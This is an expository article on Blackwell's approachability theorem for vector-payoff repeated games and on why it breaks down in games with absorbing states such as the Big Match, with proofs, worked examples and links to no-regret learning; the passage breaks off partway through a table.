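# Blackwell approachability in repeated games with absorbing states, and why the classical theorem fails there

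## The games: vector payoffs and absorbing states

Blackwell's approachability theorem concerns two players who play the same game repeatedly. The payoff in each round is a vector of several numbers, and one player wants the average of these vectors to approach a chosen region, whatever the other player does. David Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, found the exact condition under which this is possible when the region is convex. The theorem is now used in several fields, including machine learning, where Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010), in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*, showed that it is equivalent to the existence of algorithms that do as well in the long run as the best fixed choice in hindsight.

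All of this relies on playing the same game every day, and many decisions are not like that. *Approachability of convex sets in generalized quitting games* (Flesch, Laraki and Perchet, 2016) gives the example of a clinical trial. Doctors compare two treatments for a while, then must choose one and prescribe it to all remaining patients. Game theorists model an irreversible choice like this with an absorbing state, which play never leaves and in which the payoff never changes. Blackwell's theorem can fail in games with such states.

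### A single round

The stage game is the game played in one round. Player 1 picks a row of a table and Player 2 simultaneously picks a column, and the entry where they cross is the payoff. Player 1 wants it high and Player 2 wants it low.

In a guessing game, for example, Player 2 picks L or R, and Player 1 tries to guess which. The payoff is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

| Guessing game | L | R |
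|---|---|---|
| Guess L | 1 | 0 |
| Guess R | 0 | 1 |

The game *Odd and Even*, in which one player hides some pebbles and the other guesses whether their number is odd, goes back to the ancient Greeks and Romans, according to *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory*.

A player who always chooses the same action in this game is easy to beat, so the players randomize. A mixed action is a probability distribution over a player's actions. We write $x$ for a mixed action of Player 1, $y$ for one of Player 2, and $g(x,y)$ for the expected payoff. If Player 1 guesses L with probability $p$ and Player 2 picks L with probability $q$, the expected payoff is $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. At $p = 1/2$ this equals 1/2 for every $q$, so Player 1 can guarantee an expected payoff of 1/2. Player 2 can prevent Player 1 from expecting more than that by choosing $q = 1/2$, which makes the expected payoff 1/2 for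 every $p$.

That the two numbers agree is no accident of the example. John von Neumann's minimax theorem, part of the work that Dantzig (1956), in *Constructive Proof of the Min-Max Theorem*, dates to 1928–1941, says that in every finite game with a single number as payoff

$$\max_x \min_y g(x,y) = \min_y \max_x g(x,y).$$

On the left, Player 1 commits to a mixed action and Player 2 replies to it; on the right, Player 2 commits first. The common number is the value of the game. Player 1 therefore loses nothing by going first, as long as Player 1 announces only the probabilities and not the action drawn.

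Another way to state the theorem leads to vectors. Fix a number $c$, and suppose that for each mixed action of Player 2, Player 1 has a reply that earns at least $c$. Then Player 1 has a single mixed action that earns at least $c$ against every mixed action of Player 2.

### Two numbers instead of one

Player 1 cannot always maximize a vector payoff, because one vector may be larger than another in its first coordinate and smaller in its second. Instead, we name a target set $C$ of vectors that Player 1 would accept and ask whether Player 1 can make the payoff land in $C$. We take $C$ to be closed and convex, so it contains its boundary and the whole segment between any two of its points. The scalar question of whether Player 1 can earn at least $c$ is the case $C = [c, \infty)$.

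With vector payoffs, Player 1 can have a good reply to each action of Player 2 without having a single action that is good against all of them. Abernethy and colleagues give an example in which Player 1 chooses a number $x$ between 0 and 1, Player 2 chooses a number $y$ in the same range, and the payoff is the pair $(x, y)$. The target is the diagonal, where both coordinates are equal. If Player 1 knows $y$, the reply $x = y$ hits the target, but no single $x$ does so against every $y$.

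The example fits the guessing game if we read the two numbers as probabilities of L. Let the first coordinate of the payoff be 1 when Player 1 guesses L and 0 otherwise, and let the second be 1 when Player 2 picks L and 0 otherwise. The expected payoff is then $(p, q)$, and reaching the diagonal requires Player 1 to guess L exactly as often as Player 2 picks it. If Player 1 has to commit to $p$, Player 2 can choose $q = 1$ when $p$ is at most 1/2 and $q = 0$ when it is larger, which keeps the payoff at least $1/(2\sqrt{2})$, about 0.35, away from the diagonal.

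So the minimax theorem has no direct analogue for vector payoffs in a single play. Blackwell's condition, on which his theorem rests, requires that for every mixed action of Player 2, Player 1 has a reply that puts the expected payoff in the target set. This condition can hold even when Player 1 has no single mixed action that works against all of Player 2's.

### Many rounds

Repetition changes this, because Player 1 can now learn from what Player 2 did before. Write $i_t$ and $j_t$ for the actions on day $t$. Both players see them afterwards, so when they choose on day $t$ they know the history

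$$h_t = (i_1, j_1, \dots, i_{t-1}, j_{t-1}).$$

A strategy assigns a mixed action to every possible history. Much of what follows depends on how much of the history a player needs to use. With a stationary strategy, the player uses none of it and randomizes the same way every day, for example by guessing L with probability 1/2. With a Markov strategy, the player uses only the day number, for example by guessing L on odd days and R on even ones. In a game with several states, both kinds of strategy may also depend on the current state. With a history-dependent strategy, the player can use any of the history, for example by guessing whatever Player 2 picked yesterday.

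The average payoff after $n$ days is

$$\bar g_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} g(i_t, j_t),$$

and Player 1 now asks only that this average come close to $C$ as time goes on. For the diagonal, copying yesterday's pick is enough. Player 1's guesses are Player 2's picks shifted by a day, so after any number of days the count of L among the guesses and the count of L among the picks differ by at most one. The average payoff lies within $1/(n\sqrt{2})$ of the diagonal, which is less than 0.01 after 100 days. Player 2 can do nothing about it.

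Player 1 can match the frequencies without guessing well. If Player 2 alternates L, R, L, R and Player 1 starts with R and then copies Player 2's previous move, every guess is wrong but the frequencies match. The usefulness of approaching a set therefore depends on the set.

### An action that nobody can take back

The Big Match changes one rule of the guessing game. If Player 1 guesses L, that day's result also counts for every later day, and the players' later choices have no effect. After a guess of R, Player 1 can still choose again the next day.

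| Big Match | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Quit* (guess L) | 1* | 0* |
| Stay (guess R) | 0 | 1 |

The payoffs are the same as in the guessing game, and a star marks those that last forever. If Player 1 quits on a day when Player 2 picks L, Player 1 earns 1 that day and every day after. If Player 2 picks R that day, Player 1 earns 0 from then on. Until Player 1 quits, Player 1 earns 1 on each day Player 2 picks R and 0 on each day Player 2 picks L. Player 2 therefore faces a dilemma too, because picking L holds Player 1 to 0 for the day if Player 1 stays, but gives Player 1 a payoff of 1 forever if Player 1 quits.

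Other papers describe the same game differently. In *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory*, Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2025) let Player 2 choose 0 or 1 and make 1 the irreversible guess. *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory* describes the game with pebbles and uses payoffs of +1 and −1, so a long-run average of 0 there corresponds to 1/2 here.

The Big Match is a stochastic game, meaning that play moves among a set of states, each with its own payoff table. The current state and the two players' actions determine the probabilities of the next state. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, calls a state absorbing if play stays there with probability 1 whatever the players do. We also assume here that the payoff in such a state is constant. An absorbing game is a stochastic game with exactly one non-absorbing state. The Big Match has three states: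 a non-absorbing one where the guessing continues, and two absorbing ones that pay 1 and 0.

A quitting action ends strategic play immediately, whatever the opponent does that day. In the Big Match, only Player 1 has one. Neither player has any decisions left after Player 1 quits, so a strategy needs to cover only the histories in which Player 1 has stayed every day, and each of these is a list of Player 2's past actions. A stationary strategy for Player 1 is therefore given by one number, the daily probability of quitting. A Markov strategy is a lottery over quitting dates, and Player 1 could draw the date before the first day.

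### How the averages count a frozen payoff

There are two standard ways to boil a stream of payoffs $g_1, g_2, \dots$ down to one. The finite-horizon average weighs the first $n$ days equally and ignores the rest, as in the formula for $\bar g_n$ above. The discounted average,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \lambda (1-\lambda)^{t-1} g_t \quad \text{with } 0 < \lambda \le 1,$$

runs over all days and gives later ones less weight. A small $\lambda$ describes a patient player, much as a large $n$ describes a long game.

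A single decision to quit can determine most of the average payoff, whether or not the average is discounted. In the guessing game, one wrong guess in 100 days lowers the average by only 0.01. In the Big Match, suppose Player 1 stays for ten days, scores on all ten, and then quits on day 11 against R. The average over the 100 days is 0.1. The frozen payoff applies to 90 of the 100 days, and with $\lambda = 0.01$ its weight in the discounted average is $0.99^{10}$, also about 90 percent. If the quitting date stays fixed, this weight tends to 1 as the game gets longer or the player becomes more patient, so the contribution of the ten good days tends to 0.

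Irreversibility need not hurt Player 1, though. In a small game from Renault, each player has one action that continues and one that quits. If both continue, the day pays 0. If exactly one of them quits, the payoff is 1 for ever, and if both quit on the same day, it is 0 for ever. Player 1 can do well with a stationary strategy, quitting with the same small probability every day. If Player 2 never quits, Player 1 eventually quits alone and gets 1. If Player 2 does quit, Player 1 will most likely not quit on the same day. Player 1 loses only through the days spent waiting at 0 and the slight risk that both quit together. The discounted game has the value $1/(1+\sqrt{\lambda})$, which is about 0.91 at $\lambda = 0.01$ (Player 1 secures it by quitting with probability 1/11 each day) and tends to 1 as $\lambda$ goes to 0.

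The Big Match has value 1/2 for every horizon and every discount rate, as the guessing game does, but this assumes that Player 1 knows the horizon or the rate. It is much harder to determine what Player 1 can do without knowing how long the game will last, and researchers took about a decade to settle that question.

### Early history

Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call them the first general dynamic model of a game. In Shapley's version, according to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game*, play had a positive chance of stopping at every step, so expected total payoffs were finite, and both players had optimal stationary strategies. Blackwell's theorem on vector payoffs followed in March 1956 and covers one fixed game that the players repeat, with no states. In 1957 Dean Gillette removed the stopping from Shapley's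 model, judged play by its long-run average payoff, and introduced the Big Match. He showed that some classes of these endless games have a value, including those with perfect information, but whether all of them do remained open for many years, as Mertens and Neyman (1982) recall in *Stochastic games have a value*. Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson solved the Big Match in 1968. They found strategies that bring Player 1 arbitrarily close to 1/2 in every sufficiently long game, and these strategies depend on Player 2's past picks. Mertens and Neyman credit this work with the basic idea behind the later, more general results.

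Blackwell thus contributed to both halves of the subject, but they are hard to combine. Copying Player 2's pick from the day before worked well for approaching the diagonal in the repeated guessing game, but it can fail under the rules of the Big Match, with the pair of coordinates as the payoff. Player 1 guesses R on the first day and Player 2 picks L. On the second day Player 1 copies, guesses L and so quits, while Player 2 picks R. The payoff is now $(1, 0)$ forever, so the average converges to a point about 0.71 from the diagonal, and Player 1 cannot correct the mistake. A different strategy might do better, or the target might be out of reach for every strategy. The question is what Player 1 can still guarantee when one action is irreversible.

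## Blackwell's theorem and why it holds

When Player 1 can revise every choice, Blackwell's theorem determines which convex sets Player 1 can approach, and its proof gives a strategy for doing so. Copying Player 2's last pick was enough to approach the diagonal, but a player who copies may guess wrong every day. A more useful target in the same guessing game depends on how often Player 1 is right. For this target, the first coordinate of the payoff is 1 if Player 2 picks L, and the second is 1 if Player 1 guesses right.

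| Prediction game | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Guess L | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Guess R | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

The average payoff is then a pair $(\ell, r)$, where $\ell$ is the share of days on which Player 2 picked L and $r$ is the share of correct guesses. Player 1 wants $r \ge \max(\ell, 1-\ell)$, which means guessing correctly at least as often as by always guessing L or always guessing R. In the unit square, this target is the triangle with corners (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5).

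Lerche (2013), in *The Blackwell Prediction for 0−1 Sequences and a Generalization*, starts with the rule of guessing whichever letter has come up more often. This works if Player 2 draws every pick independently with the same probabilities. It fails if Player 2 alternates L, R, L, R and Player 1 guesses L on the first day and R on later ties, because Player 1 is then wrong every day after the first. Every rule without randomness has this weakness, since Player 2 can work out the next guess and pick the other letter. Tossing a fair coin every day prevents this, but Player 1 is then right only half the time even if Player 2 always picks L. Player 1 therefore has to randomize with probabilities that depend on the past.

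### Approachable and excludable sets

Write $d(z, C)$ for the distance from a point $z$ to the nearest point of $C$. In Blackwell's definition, as Perchet and Quincampoix, in *On an unified framework for approachability in games with or without signals*, state it, $C$ is approachable by Player 1 if for every $\varepsilon > 0$ Player 1 has a strategy, and there is a day $N$, such that against every strategy of Player 2

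$$\mathbb{E}\big[d(\bar g_n, C)\big] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } n \ge N.$$

In this definition, the day $N$ does not depend on Player 2's strategy, so Player 2 cannot postpone the approach indefinitely. The inequality also holds on every day from $N$ on, so Player 1 need not know when the game will end.

A set $C$ is excludable by Player 2 if, for some $\delta > 0$, Player 2 can approach the set of points whose distance from $C$ is at least $\delta$. No set is both approachable and excludable, but it is not obvious that every set must be one or the other.

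*Approachability, Regret and Calibration implications and equivalences* (Perchet, 2018) uses a stricter definition. A single strategy must work for every $\varepsilon$, and the realized average must settle near $C$ both in expected distance and with high probability. For convex sets the difference does not matter, because Blackwell's strategy meets both definitions.

### Two forms of the condition

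Blackwell's condition has two forms that look quite different, one of which is about directions. Let $z$ be a point outside $C$, let $\pi$ be the nearest point of $C$, and consider the hyperplane (a line, in the plane) through $\pi$ perpendicular to the segment from $\pi$ to $z$. All of $C$ lies on the hyperplane or on the side away from $z$. If some point $c$ of $C$ lay on the same side as $z$, the segment from $\pi$ to $c$ would belong to $C$ by convexity, and points on it just past $\pi$ would be closer to $z$ than $\pi$ is.

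The half-space form requires that, for every such $z$, Player 1 has a mixed action $x$ that puts the expected payoff on the side of $C$, whatever Player 2 does:

$$\langle g(x,y) - \pi,\; z - \pi \rangle \le 0 \quad \text{for every } y.$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. It is positive if the two vectors form an acute angle, zero if they are perpendicular and negative if the angle is obtuse.

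Suppose the average in the prediction game is (0.5, 0.3). The nearest point of the target is the tip of the triangle, (0.5, 0.5), and the line through it is horizontal. If Player 1 guesses L and R with equal probability, the expected payoff is (1, 0.5) against L and (0, 0.5) against R, and both lie on the line. With any other probabilities, Player 2 could make the expected payoff fall below the line. For example, if Player 1 guessed L with probability 0.6, Player 2 could pick R, and the expected payoff would be (0, 0.4).

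At (0.6, 0.5), the nearest point is (0.55, 0.55) and the line is the diagonal $r = \ell$. Player 1 guesses L with certainty, which gives a payoff of (1, 1) or (0, 0), both on the diagonal. If Player 1 guessed R with any positive probability, Player 2 could pick L and move the expected payoff toward (1, 0), on the wrong side of the line. Suppose this average comes after 100 days, so that Player 2 has picked L on 60 of them and Player 1 has been right on 50. A guess of L on day 101 raises both counts by one or leaves both unchanged. The gap between the counts stays at 10, so the gap between the averages falls from 10/100 to 10/101.

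The tip of the triangle remains the nearest point wherever $r$ is below both $\ell$ and $1-\ell$. There Player 1 tilts the coin so that both possible expected payoffs fall on the line through the tip. This means guessing L with probability

$$\frac12 + \frac{\ell - 1/2}{1 - 2r},$$

which is 0.625 at (0.55, 0.3).

The other form, the response form from the previous section, requires that for every $y$ there is an $x$ with $g(x,y) \in C$. It is easier to check. If Player 2 picks L with probability $q \ge 1/2$, Player 1 guesses L and the expected payoff is $(q, q)$. If $q < 1/2$, Player 1 guesses R and the expected payoff is $(q, 1-q)$. Both points are in the target. No single $x$ works for every $y$, since Player 1 must guess L with certainty against $q = 1$ and R against $q = 0$.

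In the response form, Player 1 moves second but has to hit $C$ itself, whereas in the half-space form Player 1 moves first and only has to hit a half-space. The minimax theorem shows that the two forms are equivalent for closed convex sets. The proof below follows one by Abernethy and colleagues.

Assume the response form, take a point $z$ outside $C$ with nearest point $\pi$, and consider the ordinary game with the single number

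$$f(x,y) = \langle g(x,y) - \pi,\; z - \pi \rangle$$

as its payoff, which Player 1 wants to keep low. Against each $y$, Player 1 has a reply that puts $g(x,y)$ in $C$, and all of $C$ lies where the inner product is at most zero. So $\max_y \min_x f(x,y) \le 0$. The minimax theorem turns this into $\min_x \max_y f(x,y) \le 0$, which says that some $x$ keeps $f$ at or below zero against every $y$. That is the half-space form at $z$. With the direction fixed, only one number matters, and Player 1 loses nothing by committing first.

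For the converse, suppose the response form fails. Then Player 2 has a mixed action $y_0$ against which no $x$ puts the expected payoff in $C$. The payoffs $g(x, y_0)$ that Player 1 can still produce form a closed, bounded and convex set $U$ that does not meet $C$. Choose $z$ in $U$ and $\pi$ in $C$ as close together as possible. Because $U$ is convex, no point of $U$ lies nearer to $C$ in the direction $z - \pi$ than $z$ does, so

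$$\langle g(x,y_0) - \pi,\; z - \pi \rangle \ge \|z - \pi\|^2 > 0 \quad \text{for every } x,$$

and the half-space form fails at $z$.

Blackwell's main theorem used the half-space form, and Abernethy and colleagues describe the response form as essentially one of his corollaries. Checking the response form is easy in the prediction game but not in general. Perchet cites Mannor and Tsitsiklis's result that deciding whether a convex set is approachable is NP-hard, even if the set is the single point 0. Following the strategy takes much less computation, since each day Player 1 only has to find a nearest point and solve one ordinary game whose payoff is a single number.

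### Why the average gets closer

Blackwell's strategy applies the half-space form again each day. After day $n$, Player 1 looks at the average $\bar g_n$. If $\bar g_n$ is in $C$, Player 1 can play anything. Otherwise, Player 1 finds the nearest point $\pi_n$ of $C$ and draws the next action from the mixed action that the half-space form gives for $z = \bar g_n$.

To see that this works, write $d_n$ for the distance from $\bar g_n$ to $C$ and $g_{n+1}$ for the payoff on day $n+1$. The new average is a mixture of the old average and the new payoff:

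$$\bar g_{n+1} - \pi_n = \frac{n}{n+1}(\bar g_n - \pi_n) + \frac{1}{n+1}(g_{n+1} - \pi_n).$$

The old nearest point $\pi_n$ may no longer be the nearest one, but it is still in $C$, so $d_{n+1}$ is at most the length of this vector. Squaring gives

$$d_{n+1}^2 \le \frac{n^2}{(n+1)^2}\, d_n^2 + \frac{2n}{(n+1)^2}\,\langle \bar g_n - \pi_n,\; g_{n+1} - \pi_n\rangle + \frac{1}{(n+1)^2}\,\|g_{n+1} - \pi_n\|^2.$$

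The middle term, or cross term, is the dangerous one. It can be of order $1/n$ each day, and such amounts add up without limit. Now take the expectation given the history so far. The players draw their actions on day $n+1$ independently, so the expected value of $g_{n+1}$ is $g(x,y)$ for the mixed actions they use that day. Player 1 chose $x$ so that the inner product is at most zero for every $y$, including whichever $y$ Player 2 has based on the same history. So we can drop the cross term. (If $\bar g_n$ is already in $C$, then $\pi_n = \bar g_n$ and the term is zero anyway.)

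The last term is at most $M^2/(n+1)^2$, where $M$ bounds the distance from any payoff to any nearest point that can arise. Multiplying by $(n+1)^2$ leaves

$$(n+1)^2\, \mathbb{E}[d_{n+1}^2] \le n^2\, \mathbb{E}[d_n^2] + M^2.$$

The quantity $n^2\,\mathbb{E}[d_n^2]$ therefore grows by at most $M^2$ a day and is at most $nM^2$ after $n$ days. Dividing by $n^2$, and using the fact that an average is never larger than the root of the average square, we get

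$$\mathbb{E}[d_n^2] \le \frac{M^2}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[d_n] \le \frac{M}{\sqrt n}.$$

*Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2026) states the bound for targets that contain the origin, with $M$ replaced by twice the length of the longest payoff vector. In the prediction game, every payoff is a corner of the unit square, and its squared distance from the tip (0.5, 0.5) is 1/2. Lerche obtains the bound $\mathbb{E}[d_n^2] \le 1/(2n)$, so after 5,000 days the root-mean-square distance is at most 0.01.

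No strategy for Player 1 can improve on the order $1/\sqrt n$ in this game. If Player 2 picks by a fair coin, each guess is right with probability 1/2, however Player 1 chooses it. The share $r$ of right guesses then falls short of 1/2 by about $0.2/\sqrt n$ on average, counting a surplus as zero. Every point of the target has $r \ge 1/2$, so the average distance to the target is at least this shortfall.

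The bounds so far concern one date at a time, but the same inequality also controls all later dates together. Add to $d_n^2$ the sum of the terms $M^2/(k+1)^2$ still to come, which is at most $M^2/n$. The total never rises in expectation, and its expected value on day $n$ is at most $2M^2/n$. Doob's inequality, which limits how high such a process can climb, then gives

$$\mathbb{P}\big(d_m \ge \eta \text{ for some } m \ge n\big) \le \frac{2M^2}{\eta^2 n}.$$

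With Lerche's constant, the average in the prediction game has at most a 1 percent chance of ever being 0.05 or more from the target after day 40,000. For convex sets, Perchet also derives bounds that shrink exponentially in $n$.

The last term shrinks quickly because a new day makes up only $1/(n+1)$ of the average. Lerche reports Riedel's result that, in the prediction game, an average that weights the days unequally still converges to the target if the weights grow like a power of $n$. Convergence fails if they grow exponentially, which keeps the newest day's share of the total weight fixed.

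To follow the strategy, Player 1 only needs to know the current average, as Soulaimani, Quincampoix and Sorin (2009) point out in *Repeated Games and Qualitative Differential Games*. The strategy does not depend on the order of past events or the length of the game. Player 1 does need some feedback, however. Katz, in *Infinitely Repeatable Games*, a paper from a doctoral thesis that Blackwell supervised, studied the case where Player 1 learns nothing about Player 2's choices. A closed set is then approachable only if one fixed mixed action keeps the expected payoff in the set whatever Player 2 does. Repetition therefore does not help Player 1 without feedback, and the prediction target is not approachable.

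### Why the condition is necessary

If the response form fails, Player 2 can keep Player 1 out of $C$ by playing $y_0$ every day, where $y_0$ is again a mixed action for which no $g(x, y_0)$ lies in $C$. The set $U$ of payoffs that Player 1 can produce against $y_0$ is closed and bounded, so it lies at some distance $\delta > 0$ from $C$.

Whatever strategy Player 1 uses, the expected payoff on each day, given the history, is in $U$. Since $U$ is convex, the average of these expected payoffs is also in $U$. By the law of large numbers, the difference between the realized average payoff and this average tends to 0 at a rate that does not depend on Player 1's strategy. The realized average therefore eventually stays close enough to $U$ to be more than $\delta/2$ away from $C$, so Player 2 excludes $C$.

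Suppose Player 1 wants to be right on at least 60 percent of days. If Player 2 picks by flipping a fair coin, the expected payoff is (0.5, 0.5) whatever Player 1 does, and this point is 0.1 away from the target.

Player 1 can approach a closed convex set if it satisfies the response form, and Player 2 can exclude it otherwise. This property is called determinacy. For the set $[c, \infty)$, it means that either Player 1 can guarantee a long-run average of at least $c$, or Player 2 can hold the average below $c$ by a fixed margin. With vector payoffs, Player 1 generally has to react to past play, while Player 2 can exclude a convex set with a stationary strategy.

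Blackwell's strategy remains useful against an excludable target. Let $\delta$ be the largest distance from $C$ that Player 2 can enforce in a single round by announcing a mixed action and letting Player 1 reply. Perchet shows that if Player 1 keeps projecting onto $C$ and solving the resulting scalar game, the average payoff comes within $\delta$ of $C$ in the limit. Player 1 does not need to know $\delta$ or even that $C$ is excludable. With the 60 percent target, Player 1 tosses a fair coin whenever the share of right guesses is below 0.6, and that share ends up at most 0.1 below the target.

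### Sets that are not convex

The response form no longer guarantees approachability when the target is not convex. For example, take a game with scalar payoffs and the target $C = \{-1, 1\}$.

| Game with a gap | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | −3 |

If Player 2 picks L with probability $q$, Player 1 can produce any expected payoff from $3q - 3$ to $3q$. This interval has length 3 and always contains −1 or 1, so the response form holds. But Player 2 can exclude the set by picking R whenever the total payoff so far is positive and L otherwise. The total then stays between −3 and 3, so the average tends to 0. This strategy uses the history, which Player 2 never needs to do to exclude a convex set.

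The half-space condition extends better to nonconvex sets. A point outside such a set may have several nearest points, but the inequality need only hold for one of them. The squared-distance argument still works because it doesn't use convexity. A closed set with this property is called a B-set. Soulaimani and colleagues credit Spinat with the converse, that every approachable closed set contains a B-set.

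Determinacy fails, however, because some nonconvex sets are neither approachable nor excludable. In 1992, Vieille restored it in *Weak Approachability* by proving that every set is either weakly approachable or weakly excludable. Weak approachability lets Player 1 choose a different strategy for each horizon, known in advance, and weak excludability gives Player 2 the same freedom. According to Soulaimani and colleagues, Vieille replaced the random payoffs with their expected values, passed to a continuous-time game of fixed duration, and translated the players' strategies back to the repeated game.

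### Having no regret

The prediction target has a meaning well beyond guessing games. Regret is the difference between what the best fixed action would have earned against Player 2's actual picks and what Player 1 did earn. Guessing L every day would have been right on a share $\ell$ of the days, and guessing R every day on a share $1-\ell$, so the average regret in the prediction game is

$$\max(\ell, 1-\ell) - r.$$

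Regret is 0.2 at (0.5, 0.3) and 0.1 at (0.6, 0.5). It is zero or negative exactly when the average is in the target. Regret is at most $\sqrt 2$ times the distance to the target, so Lerche's bound implies an expected average regret of at most $1/\sqrt n$. After 10,000 days, Player 1 can expect to be within one percentage point of the better fixed guess, against any opponent and without any forecast.

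Having no regret is a modest standard in some ways. If Player 2 alternates between L and R, each fixed guess is right half the time, so Player 1 has no regret if he is right half the time, even though anyone who spotted the pattern could be right every day. The comparison also assumes that Player 2's picks would stay the same, but a real opponent might have picked differently if Player 1 had played differently.

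The construction extends to any finite number of actions. Let coordinate $k$ of the payoff vector be what action $k$ would have earned that day minus what Player 1 earned, and let the target be the set of vectors with no positive coordinate. Georgia Tech's *Boosting, Blackwell Approachability, and Calibration* (2026) verifies the response form in one step. If Player 1 knows Player 2's mixed action, Player 1 can play a best response, and no other action does better in expectation. Blackwell's theorem therefore gives Player 1 a strategy whose average regret tends to zero. According to Abernethy and colleagues, James Hannan constructed the first such strategy in 1956, and Blackwell pointed out at about the same time that one can be derived from approachability.

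Abernethy and colleagues proved that regret minimization, one of many applications of approachability, is just as powerful as approachability itself. They showed how to turn any no-regret algorithm for online linear optimization into a strategy for approaching a convex set. In online linear optimization, a learner picks a point from a bounded convex set each day, then sees a loss vector and incurs a loss equal to the inner product of the point and the vector.

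The conversion is easiest to follow if $C$ is a cone, meaning a convex set that contains the whole ray from the origin through each of its points. Consider the directions $\theta$ of length at most 1 that satisfy $\langle \theta, c\rangle \le 0$ for every $c$ in $C$. The distance from the average payoff to $C$ equals the largest value of $\langle \theta, \bar g_n\rangle$ over these directions. Each day, the no-regret algorithm proposes a direction $\theta_t$, and Player 1 answers with the mixed action that the half-space form provides for it. The algorithm then receives $\langle \theta_t, g_t\rangle$ as its reward, where $g_t$ is now the expected payoff given Player 1's mixed action. By the choice of that action, the reward is never positive. Since the algorithm has little regret, the best fixed direction would have earned only slightly more on average. But what the best fixed direction would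 have earned on average is precisely the distance to $C$, so

$$d(\bar g_n, C) \le \frac{\text{total regret after } n \text{ days}}{n}.$$

For other bounded convex sets, Abernethy and colleagues add a coordinate that always equals 1, which turns the problem into one about a cone and weakens the guarantee by only a constant factor. Conversely, they also show how to turn an approachability strategy into a no-regret algorithm. Perchet's survey includes calibration, a criterion for probability forecasts, among these equivalences.

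The equivalence concerns algorithms and does not make the goals interchangeable. Lee and colleagues give the example of gradient equilibrium, a newer goal in which a learner makes the average slope of a series of loss functions tend to zero. A sequence of decisions can achieve gradient equilibrium without having vanishing regret, or the reverse, but an algorithm for either problem can be used as a component in solving the other.

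The conversions also allow strategies other than Blackwell's. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) studies a stricter kind of regret, in which Player 1 also compares the results with those of rules such as "guess R on every day when you guessed L". Its algorithm finds a separating hyperplane by solving an auxiliary minimax game, whereas Blackwell's strategy uses the hyperplane that touches the target at the nearest point. Both methods use the same calculation with squared distances.

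## What the proof needs and absorption removes

Blackwell's approach relies on four facts that can go unstated when the same payoff matrix is repeated every day. The same payoffs are available tomorrow, a single day barely changes the average, and Player 1 can correct a bad average later and start afresh at any time. A quitting action makes all four false. Perchet excludes stochastic games from his survey of approachability, remarking that one choice may determine the whole sequence of outcomes in them.

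### Four premises and a quitting action

The proof needs the same payoff table to be available every day, because Player 1 must have a mixed action that satisfies the half-space condition whenever the average payoff is outside the target set $C$. After Player 1 quits, every payoff is $a$, whatever either player does. If $a$ lies outside $C$, the average converges to $a$, and once it is close enough, every further payoff lies on the wrong side of the separating hyperplane, so no action can satisfy the half-space condition.

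In the proof, we dropped the cross term because its expected value was never positive. After absorption, it adds about $2n\,d(a,C)^2$ to $n^2 d_n^2$ on each new day. Over $n$ days these amounts add up to about $n^2 d(a,C)^2$, which is just enough to keep the distance at $d(a,C)$.

The weight of a single day matters too. In an ordinary repeated game of $T$ days, each day has weight $1/T$ in the average. The squares of these weights add up to $1/T$, which is where the error of order $1/\sqrt T$ comes from. But if Player 1 quits on day $t$, that day's result has weight

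$$\frac{T-t+1}{T}.$$

For a fixed $t$, this weight tends to 1 as the game gets longer, so the effect of one random draw on the average never fades. Flesch and colleagues note that classical machine learning also assumes that a mistake at one stage has small consequences.

Blackwell's strategy works despite many mistakes, as long as Player 1 can respond to them. In the prediction game, each wrong guess lowers the share of correct guesses, but Player 1 chooses the next mixed action based on the new average, and the errors cancel over time. If a wrong guess ends the game, Player 1 still knows the average but can no longer influence it.

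Blackwell's strategy works for every horizon, so it never needs a restart. Restarts matter when Player 1 only has a strategy for a horizon known in advance. Suppose a strategy for 100 days brings the expected average payoff within $\varepsilon$ of $C$. In an ordinary repeated game, Player 1 can forget the past every 100 days and play it again. The overall average is the mean of the block averages, so by convexity its expectation is also within $\varepsilon$ of $C$, apart from the effect of an unfinished last block, whose weight shrinks over time. Player 1 can reduce the error further with the doubling trick, which makes each block twice as long as the one before. Flesch and colleagues cite this trick as the reason that, without irreversible moves, knowing the horizon makes no difference for a convex target.

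With a quitting action, a strategy that works in each block can fail when the blocks are played in sequence. In the Big Match with one-day blocks, quitting with probability 1/2 earns 1/2 in expectation against either column. If Player 1 repeats this mix each day until quitting and Player 2 always picks R, Player 1 quits by day 10 with probability 1023/1024 and earns 0 every day after quitting. The mix gives the two rows equal weight in the one-day game, but repeating it puts nearly all the weight on the quitting row.

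*Online Learning and Blackwell Approachability in Quitting Games* (Flesch, Laraki and Perchet, 2016) finds that the conditions for approaching a set differ drastically between known and unknown horizons. For example, in a variant of the Big Match, Player 1 can approach the target {0} only if the horizon is known.

### Steering in the Big Match

Let the target in the Big Match be $[1/2, 1]$, so Player 1 wants to average at least 1/2 a day. The one-stage table satisfies Blackwell's condition because if Player 2 picks L with probability $q$, quitting earns $q$ and staying earns $1-q$, and at least one of these is 1/2 or more. The table also satisfies the half-space form of the condition, which requires that when the average is below 1/2, Player 1 has a mixed action that earns at least 1/2 against both columns. The even mix is the only such action.

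Suppose Player 1 follows Blackwell's strategy and ignores absorption. Player 1 mixes evenly when the average is below 1/2. On the first day, and whenever the average is at least 1/2, the strategy allows any action, and Player 1 stays. Player 2 can compute the same average, so Player 2 knows whether Player 1 will stay or mix, and picks L when Player 1 stays and R when Player 1 mixes.

| Day | Player 1 | Player 2 | Chance that play continues | Average so far if it does |
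|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay | L | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Even mix | R | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Stay | L | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Even mix | R | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 5 | Stay | L | 1/4 | 2/5 |
| 6 | Even mix | R | 1/8 | 1/2 |

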